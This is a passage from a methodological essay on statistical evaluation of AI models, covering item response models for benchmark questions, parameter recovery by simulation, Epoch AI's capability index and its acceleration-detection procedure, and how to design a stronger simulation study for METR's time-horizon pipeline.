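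Real work may also be harder for AI models than the tasks in either suite. Faisal cites calculations by the author and investor Ramez Naam, who used data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published about real tasks. After an adjustment, Naam estimates the horizon at 80% success to be about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as high. Those ratios are far larger than any that the modelling choices for Opus 4.6 would produce. They come from a change in the tasks, which the confidence interval for METR's own suite was not meant to cover.

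## Item response models of benchmark questions

An item response model estimates the difficulty of each benchmark question and the ability of each AI model together, from the AI models' answers. It does not need the human completion times that are used to measure task difficulty for a time horizon. Psychometricians developed item response models for human tests and routinely check them by simulation. AI researchers have now adopted both the models and the simulation checks.

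### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

In the one-parameter logistic model, or Rasch model, AI model i answers question j correctly with probability

P = σ(θᵢ − bⱼ),

where θᵢ is the AI model's ability, bⱼ is the question's difficulty and σ is the logistic function used for time horizons. If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, it is 73%.

The two-parameter model also gives each question a discrimination aⱼ, which sets how sharply the question separates strong AI models from weak ones:

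P = σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)).

An AI model one unit above the difficulty then has a 95% chance of success if the discrimination is 3, but only 57% if it is 0.3. (The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of single questions.)

Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the models' predictions, so the analyst has to fix a zero point, for example by setting the average ability to zero. The two-parameter model also needs a unit, because doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving all discriminations leaves the predictions the same. Reversing the sign of every parameter also leaves them the same, so programs normally require positive discriminations. The one-parameter model fixes the unit by setting every discrimination to 1.

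### Why joint estimation is harder

The one-parameter model has a concave log-likelihood, like the Bradley–Terry model. The two-parameter model does not, because it multiplies two unknowns. Write the log-odds of a right answer as cθ + β, where the slope c is the discrimination and β = −cb. For a single answer x, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong, the mixed second derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to c and θ is

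(x − p) − p(1 − p)cθ.

The first term, the prediction error, has no counterpart in logistic regression. It can be positive or negative, so the log-likelihood can curve upward in some directions.

For example, suppose an AI model answers 88% of a group of similar questions correctly, and β is zero. A slope of 4 and an ability of 0.5 fit this perfectly, and so do a slope of 0.5 and an ability of 4. At the midpoint, both are 2.25 and the predicted success rate is 99%, which fits badly. The log-likelihood is therefore not concave, because a concave function cannot dip between two equally high points. Fixing the scale rules out this pair, but every prediction still multiplies slope by ability.

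Programs often update the abilities with the question parameters held fixed, then update the question parameters with the abilities held fixed, and repeat. Each step is a concave problem, but the full procedure can still stop at a local maximum below the global one. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) use this scheme in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* and note that convergence does not establish a global optimum. A simulation check that starts the fit at the generating parameters could miss such local maxima.

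Joint estimation has another problem, even in the one-parameter model. The large-sample theorem assumes a fixed number of parameters, but each additional AI model adds an unknown ability. For example, a test might have only two questions, whose difficulties differ by d. AI models that get both right or both wrong provide no information about d. Among those that get exactly one right, the odds that they got the easier question right are e^d. Joint maximum likelihood estimates the ability of all these AI models as halfway between the two estimated difficulties, so the fitted odds are the exponential of half the estimated difference. To match the data, the estimated difference has to be 2d, twice the true value, however many AI models take the test.

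This bias shrinks as the number of questions grows, so it matters little for long benchmarks. Marginal maximum likelihood avoids it by averaging over an assumed distribution of abilities, usually normal, when estimating the question parameters, but the estimates then depend on that assumption.

### Few AI models, many questions

Human tests often have thousands of test takers and perhaps a hundred questions, while AI benchmarks have many questions and few models to answer them. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), which introduces the benchmark ProofGrid, estimates each question's two parameters from only 24 right or wrong answers.

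A short calculation shows how little that is. Suppose we knew the abilities of 30 AI models exactly, and they followed a standard normal distribution. For a question with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, each AI model's answer carries about 0.144 units of Fisher information about the discrimination. The standard error is then

1 / √(30 × 0.144) = 0.48,

and the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.06 to 1.94. A standard error of 0.1 would take about 700 AI models. Adding questions doesn't help, because each new question brings two more parameters. It does help with the abilities, since every question adds information about every AI model.

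Some estimates have no finite value. If the ten strongest AI models answer a question correctly and all the others fail, the question's estimated discrimination grows without limit, as the slope of a time-horizon curve does under perfect separation. If nearly every AI model passes or nearly every one fails, the estimated difficulty can also diverge. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe both problems in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They fitted the two-parameter model to eight safety benchmarks, using 192 AI models and the 5,067 questions that remained after they removed those that no AI model answered or that all answered alike.

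To see how stable the discriminations were, they split the AI models into two halves, picked the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in one half, and measured how much of that discrimination remained in the other. On two of the benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, only 28% and 38% remained. When they added priors, which pull extreme estimates toward typical values, the shares rose to 68% and 76%. Some loss is inevitable, because the highest estimates are often high partly by chance, and each half contains only about 96 AI models. But a loss of about two thirds means that most of the apparent discrimination of those questions was noise.

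The same noise can make a simulation check overstate how precisely the real benchmark measures ability. If an analyst uses the unstable estimates as generating parameters, the simulated questions will be much sharper than the real ones, and sharper questions carry more information about ability on average.

### What 18,000 simulated conditions found

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of these difficulties. They took question parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and simulated answers under three item response models. Across 18,000 simulation conditions, they compared four estimation tools: marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and a neural network.

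The classical tools could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The tools that scaled could give unreliable rankings and question parameters if there were few AI models or their abilities were not normally distributed. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, reports that Jiang and colleagues found poor recovery of question parameters with 30 test takers, which fits the calculation above. According to Bulut, Jiang and colleagues recommend that researchers check recovery by simulating from their own fitted model.

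That is sensible advice, since the answer depends on the number of AI models, the number of questions and the estimation tool, and a general study can't cover every combination. Jiang and colleagues' design is also tougher than the usual check in that the simulated abilities may be skewed or clustered, as in real benchmarks. It can therefore reveal when a tool relies on abilities being normally distributed. The simulated answers still follow an item response model.

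### One model, five programs

In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) compared five programs for fitting the two-parameter model, including one of their own. On simulated data, the Python package py-irt, which uses variational inference, was substantially less accurate than the others, so they left it out of their applications to real data.

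On real data, the R package mirt, which uses the classical expectation-maximisation algorithm, failed to converge on four of six large benchmark suites with 2,211 AI models each. Those four suites had between 1,192 and 12,032 questions, and mirt converged on the two smaller ones, which had 541 and 756. Qu and colleagues attribute the failures to ill-conditioned data, such as questions that almost every AI model answers the same way, so size is not the only cause. A simulation with well-behaved questions could miss this failure.

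Their own program was 41 to 86 times as fast as the fastest alternative on the six suites, and in simulations it was at least as accurate as its competitors. But its stopping rule uses the relative change in the log-likelihood, which can end a slow search too early. The largest suite has 26.6 million answers. If each contributes about −0.5 to the log-likelihood, a tolerance of one part in a million would stop the search as soon as a step gained less than about 13 units.

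Someone who fits the same formula with another package therefore has to repeat a published recovery study.

### Standard errors that match the actual spread

Takayama and Shimizu ran one of the more careful checks. Their method combines right or wrong answers with the probability that an AI model assigns to the correct option of a multiple-choice question. It treats both as measurements with the same expected value, σ(1.702 aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)), where the constant 1.702 only changes the unit of discrimination.

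For the main recovery test, they simulated 100 AI models answering 100 questions, with 100 replicates. They drew discriminations between 0.5 and 2, difficulties between −2 and 2, and abilities from a standard normal distribution. The search started the abilities at the log-odds of the AI models' overall scores, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. It started each question's intercept β at the log-odds of the question's success rate, and every slope c at 1.

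They then varied the number of AI models from 25 to 1,000 and compared three measures of uncertainty in the question parameters: sandwich standard errors, bootstrap standard errors from 200 resamples, and the actual spread across replicates. The three agreed closely. They ran only 100 replicates, but averaging over 100 questions reduces the Monte Carlo error.

Takayama and Shimizu made the comparison only on the datasets they retained, and they report sandwich standard errors only for fits that passed a curvature test. The comparison therefore gives no assurance to users whose data fail that test. Standard errors can also match the spread of the estimates when the estimates are biased, so the agreement does not establish that confidence intervals have the right coverage.

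Surprisingly, adding AI models with right or wrong answers to a sample that already had probabilities could at first make the question parameters less accurate in the simulations, because the method gives noisy and precise observations equal weight. The size of this effect depends on how noisy the probabilities are assumed to be. For a question with a 50% success rate, the simulated probabilities had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.5 for a single right or wrong answer. Takayama and Shimizu based the lower figure on published measurements of how much such probabilities fluctuate, but they call their noise formula heuristic.

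Their real application differs from the simulation in important ways. They fitted MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with data from 6,544 AI models. For 3,697 questions (26%), the estimated discrimination was exactly zero, which leaves the difficulty undefined. In high school mathematics, the average discrimination was 0.16. The simulations contained no question below 0.5, so they did not test the estimator at the low discriminations found in a large part of the real benchmark. The program also differed slightly, because the real fits began from stored results instead of the data-based start and added a weak penalty to stabilise the estimates.

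The assumption of equal expected values also fails in the real data. If an AI model gives the correct option a probability of 60% on every question, its average probability is 60%, but its accuracy is 100% when it picks the most probable option. For the 22 AI models with both kinds of data, ability estimates tended to be higher from right-or-wrong answers than from probabilities. The simulation could not reveal this because it generated both kinds of data with equal expected values.

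### How rescaling can hide errors

In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) asked 17 AI models to grade students' short answers to science questions. They fitted a one-parameter model that treats each student answer as a question, which may be easy or hard to grade. An extra term allows each grader to do better or worse on particular exam questions. They then followed the standard procedure exactly, simulating new results from the fitted model and refitting the model to them. They did this ten times for each of two datasets.

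| | Simulated data: correlation with generating values | Real data: correlation between two halves |
|---|---|---|
| Grader ability, SciEntsBank | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Grader ability, Beetle | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| Answer difficulty, SciEntsBank | 0.896 | 0.791 |
| Answer difficulty, Beetle | 0.895 | 0.786 |

Before comparing estimates with generating values, Cong and colleagues shifted and stretched the estimates so that both sets had the same mean and standard deviation. The shift is legitimate because the zero point is arbitrary. But a one-parameter model has a fixed unit, so the stretch is unnecessary and can hide a real error. Suppose three answers have difficulties of −2, 0 and 2, and the program estimates −1, 0 and 1. Stretching makes the measured error zero, even though a grader of ability 0 has a 12% chance of grading the hardest answer correctly and the original estimates imply 27%.

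This kind of error is likely here because the program penalises large difficulties. For an answer that each of the 17 graders has about a 50% chance of getting right, the data supply 17 × 0.25 = 4.25 units of information and the penalty adds 1, so the estimate moves about 19% of the way toward the average. For an answer with a 90% success rate, it moves about 40%. The published recovery figures can't show how large this shrinkage is overall.

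The realignment also makes some of those figures redundant. Once the means and standard deviations match, the root mean square error is

RMSE = SD × √(2(1 − r)),

where r is the correlation. The reported error of 0.505 for SciEntsBank therefore adds nothing to the correlation of 0.896 except the standard deviation of the difficulties, about 1.1. It does not measure bias, which the realignment sets to zero on average. A clearer report would give the error after the shift alone, and then the correlation.

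Cong and colleagues also tested stability on real data by splitting the graders into two halves and estimating the difficulties from each. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of about 0.79, lower than the recovery correlation of 0.896 in the simulation with 17 graders. A lower correlation is expected even if the model fits well, because each half has only eight or nine graders and both sets of estimates contain noise. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the simulation result implies a correlation of only about 0.67 between halves, so the real answers were more consistent than the simulated ones. The penalty may be the reason, since it makes the fitted difficulties less spread out than the real ones, which makes simulated answers harder to tell apart.

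### Is the check a tautology?

In *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, Kang (2026) responds to the possible objection that this form of the inverse crime guaranteed the result: "This is not a tautology, but a correctly specified simulation".

Kang studies incomplete leaderboards, on which some systems have taken only the easy tests. Under the two-parameter model with a discrimination of 1, a system with ability 2 passes 73% of tests of difficulty 1, and a system with ability −0.5 passes 73% of tests of difficulty −1.5, so their averages are equal although their abilities differ greatly. Kang simulated ten systems and ten tests with 100 trials per pair, in 150 combinations of missing data and spread of difficulty. In the worst case, the rank correlation between simple averages and true abilities fell to 0.24, while the average rank correlation for a fitted two-parameter model never fell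 below 0.993. When results were missing at random, the lowest correlation for simple averages was 0.77.

Kang is right in a narrow sense. The estimator could have failed, because its likelihood is not concave and up to 70% of the results were missing, so it is informative that it recovered the ranking. The failure of simple averages is less informative, because it already follows from the 73% example.

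The objection has force against the comparison between the two methods. Kang acknowledges that the design favours methods that model difficulty, but the design cannot show that they do better on real leaderboards. Suppose most AI models find a set of Japanese questions hard (difficulty 2) and a set of English questions easy (difficulty −1). A new AI model trained mainly on Japanese takes only the Japanese questions and gets 73% right. With a discrimination of 1, its fitted ability is 3, and its predicted success rate in English is 98%. If it would actually get 73% in English too, its simple average is correct and the item response model's prediction is 25 points too high. This case never occurs in data simulated with one ability per AI model.

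Kang's simulated data also avoid problems that arise with AI benchmarks. With 100 trials per pair, a discrimination estimate rarely runs to infinity, whereas many benchmarks have thousands of questions and a single answer to each. Reporting recovery as a rank correlation also makes it look better than it is. In the simulation of language tasks, the rank correlation between true and estimated difficulties was 1, even though the hardest task had a true difficulty of 0.89 and an estimate of 0.49, and the easiest had a true difficulty of −0.72 and an estimate of −1.31. The scale's arbitrary zero point could explain a shift common to all tasks, but these two estimates are below the true values by different amounts, 0.40 and 0.59.

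Kang nevertheless advises using an item response model whenever more than 5% of results are missing or difficulties vary widely, and suggests py-irt. The simulation used different software, and py-irt did worst in the comparison by Qu and colleagues. The advice needs evidence from data that the two-parameter model did not generate.

*Microstate Response Model* (2026), a study of school tests, generated answers from five families of models and fitted four models to each dataset, with 4,096 students, 128 questions and 30 replicates. One of the five families used flexible curves that none of the fitted models shares, so no fitted model had the advantage of matching the process that generated those data. An analyst of AI benchmarks could use this design to measure how much accuracy a method loses when its assumptions are wrong. The analyst would still choose which wrong assumptions to test, so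 the simulations would omit an AI model that is strong only in Japanese unless somebody thought to include one.

### Predictions for real agents

Bulut compared simulated coverage with coverage on real results. The study asks how much of a coding agent's ability comes from its language model and how much from its scaffold, the program that supplies tools, prompts and retries. It uses a one-parameter model in which an agent's ability is

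language model effect + scaffold effect + pair effect.

The pair effect is the part that the other two effects do not explain. All three come from normal distributions whose variances the program estimates. For a language model and a scaffold that nobody has run together, the program adds the two known effects and widens the interval to allow for the unknown pair effect.

Following the advice of Jiang and colleagues, Bulut simulated leaderboards with 15 language models and 6 scaffolds. The simulation used two values each for the number of tasks, the share of model-scaffold pairs that had been run, the spread of scaffold effects and the spread of pair effects, giving 16 conditions with 10 replicates each. All 160 fits converged, and the estimated abilities of agents that had been run correlated 0.99 with their true abilities.

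The 95% intervals contained the true ability less often for pairs that had not been run. Bulut averaged this coverage over 40 replicates for each combination of the two spreads, and the averages ranged from 82% to 92%. The program understates the uncertainty of scaffold effects when it estimates them from only six scaffolds.

The precision of these figures is hard to determine because pairs in the same simulated leaderboard share their scaffold estimates. With 40 replicates, the Monte Carlo error at 82% would be about 6 points if all pairs in a leaderboard succeeded or failed together, and below 1 point if they were independent. The shortfall at 82% is therefore real in either case, but the one at 92% might be chance.

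Bulut then left out real runs, predicted their abilities from the remaining runs, and checked whether the intervals contained the ability estimated from each run's own results. The first four rows of the table are for SWE-bench Verified, where every run attempts 500 software tasks. The last row is for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks and usually five attempts at each.

| What the program had seen | Runs | Coverage | Average error in predicted success rate (points) |
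|---|---|---|---|
| The same pair in another run | 24 | 58% | 4.6 |
| Language model and scaffold, but not together | 36 | 94% | 7.4 |
| Only one of the two | 83 | 96% | 11.2 |
| Neither | 23 | 100% | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench: language model and scaffold | 102 | 93% | 4.1 |

For unseen pairs, real coverage was at least as good as the simulation suggested. But with 36 runs, the Wilson interval for the 94% is 82% to 98%, which includes nearly the whole simulated range.

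The 58% is the most useful number in the table. Its Wilson interval ends at 76%, so chance cannot explain the shortfall. The program assumed that a second run of the same pair would have the same ability as the first, apart from measurement error. But two submissions with the same labels can differ in scaffold version, number of attempts or prompts. The simulated leaderboards ran each pair at most once and had no hidden versions, so more simulated replicates would not have uncovered the problem, which Bulut found with 24 real runs. These predictions had almost the smallest average error, so a method can predict well and still give intervals that are much too narrow.

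The simulation also covered a much larger share of the possible pairs of language models and scaffolds than the real leaderboard does, at 30% or 60%. SWE-bench Verified has 111 language models and 65 scaffolds by Bulut's count, and its 166 runs cover at most 2.3% of the possible pairs. Because 93 of the language models appear in only one scaffold, the data barely separate the language model's effect from the scaffold's. Across all runs, the language model accounts for 53% of the variance in ability and the scaffold for 38%. Among the 35 runs in which language models and scaffolds overlap properly, the shares are 81% and 14%. Bulut concludes from the simulation that the estimated shares are not artefacts of the method. That conclusion is reasonable for the 35 runs, which resemble the simulated leaderboards, but not for all 166. Bulut separately warns that the 38% is hard to trust.

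Two of the original 168 result files were broken. One listed every task as unsolved, although the run had reported a success rate of 69.6%. The other listed 89.8% of the tasks as unsolved, although its run had reported a success rate of 52.8%. Leaving both files in raised the estimated variance of the pair effects from 0.29 to 1.67, because a capable language model in a common scaffold seemed to have failed almost completely. A simulation from that fit would have used 1.67 as the true variance, and the estimator could have recovered it well despite the broken files.

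Bulut caught the errors by comparing files with the scores their submitters had reported, which requires no statistics. But submitters had reported scores for only 41 of the 168 runs. If errors are as common in the other 127 files, about six of those also contain errors.

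## Capability indices and the detection of faster progress

A capability index fits an item response model to whole benchmarks, so it needs only overall scores and can compare AI models that share no benchmark. Researchers can use the resulting series of capability estimates, which spans several years, to check whether progress has sped up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested its method for detecting faster progress on simulated data, including data in which the speed of progress never changed.

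### How Epoch AI built the index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They collected 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs, and left out AI models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. They use the formula of the two-parameter model,

score = σ(α(C − D)),

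where C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, or discrimination. To fix the scale, they give WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. This leaves 253 free parameters, or about five scores for each. On this scale the first GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The frontier, meaning the AI models that set a new record when they came out, rose by 0.55 units a year.

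The program starts every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then minimises the sum of squared differences between predicted and observed scores, plus a penalty on large parameter values. These starting values are sensible because they put every predicted score at 50%, where the curve is steepest. Squared error flattens as predicted scores approach 0% or 100%. If an AI model scored 90%, the gradient toward a higher capability is 11 times smaller at a predicted score of 1% than at 50%, even though the prediction is much worse.

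Least squares is equivalent to maximum likelihood only if there is no penalty and the errors are normal with the same standard deviation everywhere. Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, so their errors have to shrink near the top. In the likelihood that Epoch AI adopted later, the error variance at an expected score of 95% is about a fifth of the variance at 50%. Maximum likelihood would therefore weight the 95% score about five times as heavily as the 50% score, while least squares weights both equally. The penalty also biases the estimates. For these reasons, the theory that maximum likelihood is efficient doesn't directly apply, although a simulation could still measure bias, total error and coverage.

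Measuring coverage requires intervals with a stated confidence level, and the original error bars have none. Each bar shows how far one capability can move before the loss, which the program minimises, rises by 5%. If the errors are normal with equal variance and we ignore the penalty, moving one capability by z standard errors while holding everything else fixed raises the sum of squares by z² error variances. The sum of squares is about 1,324 − 253 = 1,071 error variances, so a 5% rise is about 54 error variances, and each bar extends √54 ≈ 7 standard errors.

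A standard error calculated this way is less cautious than it sounds, because it ignores uncertainty about the benchmarks' difficulties. The error bar's width also depends on data about other AI models. If Epoch AI doubled the number of scores by testing other AI models, the total loss would roughly double and the bar would become about 40% longer, even though there would be no less information about the AI model it describes.

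### Planting an acceleration

Ho and colleagues wanted to know how much data it takes to notice that progress has doubled in speed. They simulated AI models released at random dates, whose capabilities rise linearly until a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, and then rise two, four or eight times as fast. Benchmark difficulty rises at the original speed throughout. Their example settings are 600 AI models over ten years, 30 benchmarks, and random noise in capability with a standard deviation of 0.05. They test each AI model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and use only scores between 5% and 95%.

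The detection procedure uses only the simulated scores:

1. Fit the index and pick out the frontier AI models.
2. Fit a line with one bend to their capabilities, and estimate the date of the bend.
3. Divide the slope after the bend by the slope before it.
4. Report an acceleration if the ratio exceeds a threshold.

Estimating the date is important, because a real analyst would not know it.

With moderate noise, the procedure detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months when all AI models accelerated. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all AI models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

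The size of the acceleration hardly affected the detection delay, which Ho and colleagues call surprising. An eightfold acceleration should be detectable much sooner than a doubling. The delay may depend mainly on how many AI models it takes to fit a second line. Or some of the early detections may have been false alarms, which would occur at the same rate however large the acceleration was. The published equation also applies noise only to AI models released before the break. If the program follows the equation, the new trend is easier to see than it would be in real data.

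### False alarms when nothing changed

Ho and colleagues also simulated data with no acceleration, because simulations with a planted acceleration can't distinguish a good detection rule from one that always reports an acceleration. The procedure still reported an acceleration in 38% of these cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window.

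This is the most informative part of the study. The simulated scores followed the index's own model, so misspecification can't explain the false alarms.

Chance alone can make steady progress look faster. Suppose capability rises by 0.55 units a year and the estimates scatter around that line with a standard deviation of 0.1 units. A line fitted to five AI models spread evenly over three months has a slope with a standard error of 0.51 units a year. It will look at least twice as steep as the true line about 14% of the time if the analyst fixed the break date in advance, and more often if the analyst searched for it. With the same five AI models spread over a year, the probability falls below one in 100,000. The rule depends only on the ratio of the slopes, regardless of whether the later slope is based on three months of data or a year.

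How much should a detection change our minds? Suppose we think beforehand that there is a 20% chance of a real acceleration. Ho and colleagues report how quickly the procedure detects accelerations, but we also need its power, the share of real accelerations that it detects. If that is 90%, the probability of a real acceleration after a detection is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.38) = 0.37.

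| False-positive rate | Probability after a detection | Probability after no detection |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 62% | 3% |
| 38% | 37% | 4% |
| 54% | 29% | 5% |

At the average false-positive rate, a detection raises the probability of a real acceleration from 20% to 37%. Even with perfect power, it would rise only to 40%. Reaching 80% would require a false-positive rate below 6%. The absence of a detection is more informative, since it lowers the probability to 4%.

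Ho and colleagues recommend using the procedure as a monitoring tool, to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, which is a reasonable use for a procedure with a 38% false-positive rate. False alarms could have practical consequences, because AI companies now use such indices in safety evaluations. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, Anthropic used a version with its own internal benchmarks when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview.

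### A historical ratio of 1.95

On the real scores, the procedure placed the break in April 2024, with a slope of 0.352 units per year before the break and 0.689 after it. The ratio is 1.95, just under the threshold of 2, so this does not count as an acceleration under the rule.

A reader who applied the table mechanically would lower a 20% probability to 4% for a ratio of 1.95 and raise it to 37% for a ratio of 2.01, although the evidence is almost the same in both cases. It would be better to count how often the simulations give a ratio near 1.95 with a planted acceleration and how often they do without one.

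The assumed power of 90% also looks optimistic, because if progress doubled in speed, an estimate centred on the right ratio would fall below the threshold of 2 about half the time. With a power of 50%, a detection would raise the probability of an acceleration only from 20% to 25%. Checking repeatedly as new AI models come out would catch more real accelerations but also produce more false alarms.

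The case for an acceleration in 2024 therefore depends on other evidence. Ho and colleagues point out that the doubling time of METR's time horizons appeared to shorten from 7 months to 4 in the same year, which would be a 1.75-fold increase in the growth rate. The two series cover many of the same AI models, so they are not independent, but their agreement is still some evidence of an acceleration.

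Epoch AI later extended the index back to December 2021 and found that growth in frontier scores had sped up from about 8 points a year to about 15, on a new scale where GPT-5 scores 150. It warned that estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain, and those estimates help determine the earlier rate. If that rate were 10 points a year instead of 8, the acceleration would be 50% instead of nearly 90%.

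Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a better method. It fitted eight curves to the early part of each series, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, and compared how well they predicted later results. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures: the index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best predictions on all three came from fitting separate lines to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to other AI models. With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated slopes of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others.

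This is stronger evidence than a ratio of 1.95, because a curve that bends to follow noise usually predicts later results badly. However, when the analysts chose that split of the data, they already knew that progress had seemed to speed up around the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI also describes its method of ranking the curves as approximate and not a formal statistical test. Running the whole comparison on simulated series with a constant slope would show how often it finds an acceleration that isn't there.

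### What the simulated AI models lack

Every simulated AI model has a single capability, as the fitted model assumes, but the residuals from real data show at least one more dimension. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which requires understanding images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified.

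When capability has more than one dimension, the measured acceleration depends on the choice of benchmarks. Suppose progress in coding doubles in speed and progress in everything else stays the same. An index that gives coding a weight of 70% would rise about 1.7 times as fast as before, and one that gives it 30% would rise about 1.3 times as fast. This concern is realistic because the three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics. The fourth, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed none. Epoch AI adds that WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break harder to detect.

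Ho and colleagues tested how much the overall trend depends on which benchmarks are included. They refitted the model 100 times, dropping a random subset of benchmarks each time, and the slope stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of the refits. One could use the same refits to measure how much the ratio of 1.95 varies.

The simulations also assume that benchmark difficulty grows linearly. The fitted model contains no dates, so it doesn't need this assumption, but the detection results may depend on it. With steady growth, there is always a benchmark of suitable difficulty for the newest AI models, whereas real benchmarks arrive irregularly and old ones saturate. On the current scale, a benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.21 gives expected scores of about 96% at a capability of 160 and 98% at 165. Those five points of capability represent about four months of progress,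 so if the newest AI models had been tested only on saturated benchmarks, their capabilities would be very uncertain. Harder benchmarks could then reveal several months of progress at once, which would look like an acceleration.

The shape of the curve matters most in this range. When Ho and colleagues replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the typical prediction error was about 10 percentage points with either shape, so there is little evidence for choosing one over the other.

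Finally, the simulated noise in capability is normally distributed. One test of the real residuals was consistent with this, but three others rejected it. Ho and colleagues do not consider this critical because they care mainly about the frontier. But a focus on the frontier seems to make the assumption more important. Frontier AI models are by definition the most capable at their release, so the upper tail of the noise affects which AI models are on the frontier and how far they stand above the trend.

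### The Bayesian index

Epoch AI has since replaced both the error bars and the optimiser. Its September 2026 trend analysis used 90% intervals from 500 bootstrap samples. In November, Epoch AI moved to a Bayesian model. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. The fit now covers 59 benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* counts 264 AI models with a reported score.

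The new version keeps the S-shaped curve but has a proper likelihood. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that scores follow a beta distribution whose standard deviation shrinks near 0% and 100%. Each benchmark has its own noise level. The program draws thousands of parameter sets in proportion to their posterior probability, rather than searching for one best set. The reported index is the average of an AI model's capability over these draws, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

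Sampling avoids two problems that an optimiser can have, stopping early and climbing the wrong peak, but a sampler can miss a peak altogether. Epoch AI therefore runs four separate chains of draws and requires them to agree closely. This tests the computation, but it doesn't test how often the intervals contain the true value. If an AI model is unusually good at coding and most of its scores come from coding benchmarks, its interval can be narrow and still miss its general capability.

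The published intervals are also hard to use for judging an acceleration. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so neither score has any uncertainty. Both models came out after April 2024, and the line between them rises by 17.7 points a year by construction. Calculating the slope ratio within each posterior draw avoids this problem, because a ratio of slopes does not depend on the units. The draws would then give a probability that the ratio exceeds, for example, 1.5, instead of a verdict that changes between 1.95 and 2.

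Perfect scores are another difficulty, because a beta distribution can't produce a score of exactly 100%. Epoch AI records them as 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that this choice affects the index. For a benchmark whose noise has a standard deviation of 10 points at mid-range, recording a perfect score as 99.9% instead of 99% makes the published likelihood favour an expected score of 98% over one of 95% about five times as strongly. With a slope of 0.21, those expected scores are 4.5 index points apart, or about four months of progress. Other benchmarks would reduce the effect, but the strongest AI models, which determine the frontier, have the most perfect scores.

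Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. The September trend had predicted a score of about 168 for the next frontier AI model in early November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. Part of the gap may come from the change of method. A single AI model at the upper end of such an interval is also too common to establish a second acceleration.

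## How to design a stronger simulation study for an evaluation pipeline

Epoch AI learned most from the simulations in which progress never sped up. A check that simulates only from the fitted model has no such case. A stronger study uses several kinds of simulated data, each chosen because a bad result would change what the analyst does.

METR's time-horizon pipeline, which has a suite of 228 tasks and eight attempts at each, is a good example to design for. Kinniment and colleagues have since moved to a newer suite, but METR has published the results for the older one, so outsiders could run the simulation study too.

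### The plan

Morris and colleagues recommend planning a simulation study under five headings, abbreviated as ADEMP: aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands, methods, and performance measures. An estimand is the quantity that a method is supposed to estimate.

| Heading | Choice for this study |
|---|---|
| Aims | Find out whether the published horizon and its interval are reliable for weak, average and strong AI models |
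| Data-generating mechanisms | Five, each at true horizons of 4 minutes, 2 hours and 12 hours |
| Estimands | The published 50% horizon, on a log scale |
| Methods | The production code, from its usual starting point |
| Performance measures | Failures, bias, spread, coverage, interval width and false alarms |

The estimand is the published horizon, because it is a ratio of two coefficients and can be biased even when neither coefficient is. The study needs to test three true horizons because an error can cancel out at one of them, as the error from METR's old penalty nearly did for mid-range AI models.

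The simulated results should enter the pipeline as files in the same format as real ones, so that the check covers every step after grading. A second run refits the same simulated data, starting each search at the true parameters, and adds only 1,000 fits per condition. Because the likelihood has a single peak, both searches should reach the same log-likelihood, and any difference suggests a problem with the stopping rule or the search method. The reported bias and coverage come from the run that uses the pipeline's usual starting point.

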